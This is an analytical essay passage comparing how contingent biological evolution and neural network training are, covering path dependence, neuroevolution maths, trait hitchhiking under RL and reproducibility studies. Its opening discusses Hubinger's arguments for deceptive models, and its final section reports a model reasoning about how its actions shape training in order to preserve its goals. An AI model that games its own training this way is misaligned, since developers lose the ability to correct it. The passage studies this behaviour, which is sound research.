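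Pretraining also casts doubt on the order of events in the high-path-dependence argument. A language model learns a lot about what people want before its developers train it to pursue anything, so it might acquire a good version of their goal before it has any long-term goals. Hubinger accepts that his argument about the order applies only if the training objective is fairly complex.

The simplicity argument has a different weakness. To perform well, a deceptive model must also infer which behavior training rewards and act accordingly, which seems to require much the same information as an honest model needs. Hubinger replies that the deceptive model can infer this as it runs, so its weights need not contain it. But an honest model could also infer most of the details as it runs. The deceptive model is then simpler only to the extent that a simple long-term goal is easier to specify than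 whose wishes to follow, and nobody knows how large that difference is.

The amount of path dependence also affects what developers could do. If it is high, they could inspect a model early, before it becomes deceptive, and correct its proxies. If it is low, later training would tend to undo early corrections, and developers would have to change the biases of the training process.

### When random mutation amounts to gradient descent

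Some evidence about evolution would carry over to training if the two processes were mathematically alike. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that they are in one limiting case. Their procedure trains a single network without calculating any slopes:

1. Add a small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ².
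2. Measure the change in loss, ΔU.
3. Keep the mutation if the loss has not risen. Otherwise, keep it with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β means stricter selection.
4. Repeat.

For very small mutations, the weights x follow

dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U(x) + random noise.

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus noise. Averaging over many runs from the same start removes the noise. In simulations, the match also held approximately for mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

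A network with one weight shows why. Suppose the loss rises by 1 for each unit increase in the weight, β is 10, and each mutation moves the weight up or down by 0.01. The procedure keeps every downward move but only 90.5 percent of upward ones (e^−0.1). The average move is therefore about 0.0005 downwards, which matches βσ²/2, while each accepted move is about twenty times as large. The total downward drift becomes as large as the typical random displacement only after about 400 steps.

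Contingency concerns the differences between runs, which averaging hides. Suppose the loss has two equally low points, at −1 and 1, and runs that start at 0 are equally likely to end at either. Their average stays at 0, on the ridge between the two, where no run ends up. The average follows the mean of the slopes at the runs' positions. In general, this equals the slope at the average position only while the runs stay close together or the slope changes linearly with position. The proof therefore provides little evidence about whether evolution and training are equally repeatable.

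It also leaves out much of biology. Whitelam and colleagues use a single network rather than a population, and they note that more elaborate evolutionary methods don't reduce to simple gradient descent. Real mutations can also be large, like the duplication that first allowed growth on citrate.

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, obtained a similar result for a method that tries many random changes and keeps the best. As the number of candidates grows without limit and the steps shrink, the best change approaches the gradient step. But their formula for random directions implies that a realistic population is far from this limit. With only 100 weights, about one random direction in 20 million lies within 60 degrees of the gradient.

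### Twenty runs of each

*Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks* (Tkachenko, Mognetti and Maslov, 2025) compares in simulation how reproducible the two methods are. Its networks are mixtures of molecules that bind in pairs, and the binding strengths act as weights. The task was to tell three chemical mixtures apart using noisy concentrations of six input molecules.

The evolutionary version ran for 400 generations. In each generation, the program produced 150 variants by randomly altering the binding strengths and a shared concentration, tested them all on 48 samples, and kept only the best. The other version used gradient descent. The researchers ran each method 20 times on the same task and compared the strengths of the 90 possible bonds.

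No two runs produced the same network. Five of the strongest bonds recurred in most of the gradient descent runs, while only two appeared consistently under evolution. The shared concentration always rose to its maximum under gradient descent, but varied under evolution and never reached it. Even so, the two methods performed almost equally well, with gradient descent slightly ahead.

Directed steps therefore seem to have made the structure more repeatable, though far from fixed. Someone who knew only that a network performed well could have predicted a few of its strong bonds, and fewer if the network had evolved. But the two methods also penalized strong bonds differently, and the structural comparison used one set of mixtures, so the difference in repeatability may not be entirely due to whether changes were blind or directed.

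### Traits that spread without being required

The reverse inference, from a trait's having become common to its having been useful, is also unsafe. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied this in reinforcement learning, which makes a model's highly rewarded outputs more probable. Let s be how strongly an output shows some trait, and ω the factor by which a training step changes that output's probability. The change in the average level of the trait is

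ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

Biologists call this the Price equation. The covariance term is positive when outputs with the trait gain probability. The other term measures changes in a given output's trait score, and is zero when the score depends only on the output itself. Suppose half the outputs show a trait, and a training step raises their share to 60 percent. Then ω is 1.2 for outputs with the trait and 0.8 for the rest, and the covariance is 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, which equals the increase in the trait's share.

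In a simple simulation, Soubki and colleagues rewarded only a hidden quality. A trait that tended to accompany this quality became more common, and one that tended to accompany its absence became rarer, although the reward depended on neither trait. They also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that included a user's suggested answer, rewarding only correct answers. The equation closely tracked changes in how often wrong suggestions swayed the model.

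The shared equation is weaker evidence of a deep similarity than it may seem, because it follows from the definition of an average and so holds for any process that changes how common things are. The researchers also calculated ω from the model after each step, so the equation described changes that had already happened. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has the more ambitious aim of identifying the training pressures that make particular traits more common.

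*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a "replicator-like" equation for reinforcement learning, similar in form to those biologists use for competing variants. In each step, an output's probability changes in proportion to that probability times the output's advantage, plus some noise. An output that the model never produces gets no direct reinforcement, much as selection cannot favour a mutation that has not occurred. Reinforcement learning therefore resembles selection more closely than training on fixed examples does, and early luck in which outputs a model tries may matter more.

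### How the two kinds of contingency compare

The table collects results from earlier sections. The sizes are in different units, so they show where differences appear but not which process is more contingent overall.

| | Evolution | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of chance | Which mutations occur and when; drift; accidents such as the extinction in the LTEE | Initialization, data order, augmentation and rounding; engineers' choices |
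| Differences in performance | Usually small in the LTEE, though only one of twelve populations evolved growth on citrate | Very small in Jordan's image classifiers (a true standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points) |
| Differences in structure | Often the same genes in the LTEE, but rarely the same exact mutations | Similar broad groupings of inputs, but different weights and attention heads |
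| Differences in unfamiliar conditions | At least ten times as much variation on maltose as on glucose in the LTEE | Accuracy from 0 to 66 percent on one type of sentence among the BERT models |
| Regaining an old function | Fruit flies readapted within 50 generations, but later mutations blocked the cortisol receptor's direct route back | Brief retraining recovered most forgotten facts, and a higher learning rate repaired most damage from blurred images |
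| Restoring an earlier state | Impossible in nature; frozen samples in the laboratory | Exact, from a full checkpoint |

In both evolution and neural network training, inferring structure from performance is safest for coarse descriptions and for the conditions in which selection or training took place. The two processes differ in other respects, and each difference affects what we can learn about networks from biological evidence.

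A population contains many variants at once, while a training run follows a single set of weights. The fruit flies readapted quickly because they still carried old gene variants, and a network has no such reserve. It also has no true counterpart to population size. Larger batches make training less noisy, but a batch contains no competing variants that could die out by chance.

However, there may be something like inheritance between successive models. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for present models will, by default, strongly influence the behaviour of later, more powerful ones. If so, an arbitrary choice about one model could persist in its successors.

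Mutations are also undirected and usually occur one at a time, whereas a single gradient descent step can change both an early feature and the later layers that use it. Evidence that evolution could not undo something is therefore only weak evidence that training could not.

Engineers choose the loss and can measure it exactly, so they know what training favoured. Biologists often have to infer what selection favoured in the past, and what it favours shifts with climate, predators and competitors. The LTEE has a constant environment, so in this respect it is closer to training than evolution in the wild is. But developers also change the objective between pretraining and fine-tuning, and the final model may keep traces of each stage.

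### Models that reason about their own training

Training may also have a source of contingency with no clear counterpart in bacteria. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that this language model occasionally reasons about how its actions will affect later models. Højmark and Newman, of the safety organization Apollo Research, noticed what they call "update-aware reasoning" in transcripts of standard tests that did not mention training or future models, and they had not tried to elicit it. In some cases, the model reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do.

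Højmark and Newman suspect the habit grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has described such reasoning in one of its models. By the end of reinforcement learning, the reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model believed it was in training.

A bacterium's behaviour affects which genes spread, but the bacterium does not predict this effect or change its behaviour to alter it. A model that predicted how its behaviour would affect its training, and adjusted its behaviour accordingly, could help preserve whatever goals it already had, including accidental ones from early training. Hubinger's high-path-dependence argument requires such a model. The step in which the model comes to understand that it is in training is less speculative now than at the time of his talk, when he thought language models did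 not yet understand this.

GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers shared. If models generally did this, and were right about what their developers wanted, training runs could become more alike. The same reasoning in a model whose goals differed from its developers' could make early accidents harder to correct. The transcripts show that the model considers its influence on training, but not that this has changed the result. Researchers could test whether it does by branching a run from one checkpoint, removing episodes in which the model reasons about training updates from one branch and an equal number of similar episodes without such reasoning from the other, and comparing the finished models over several seeds.
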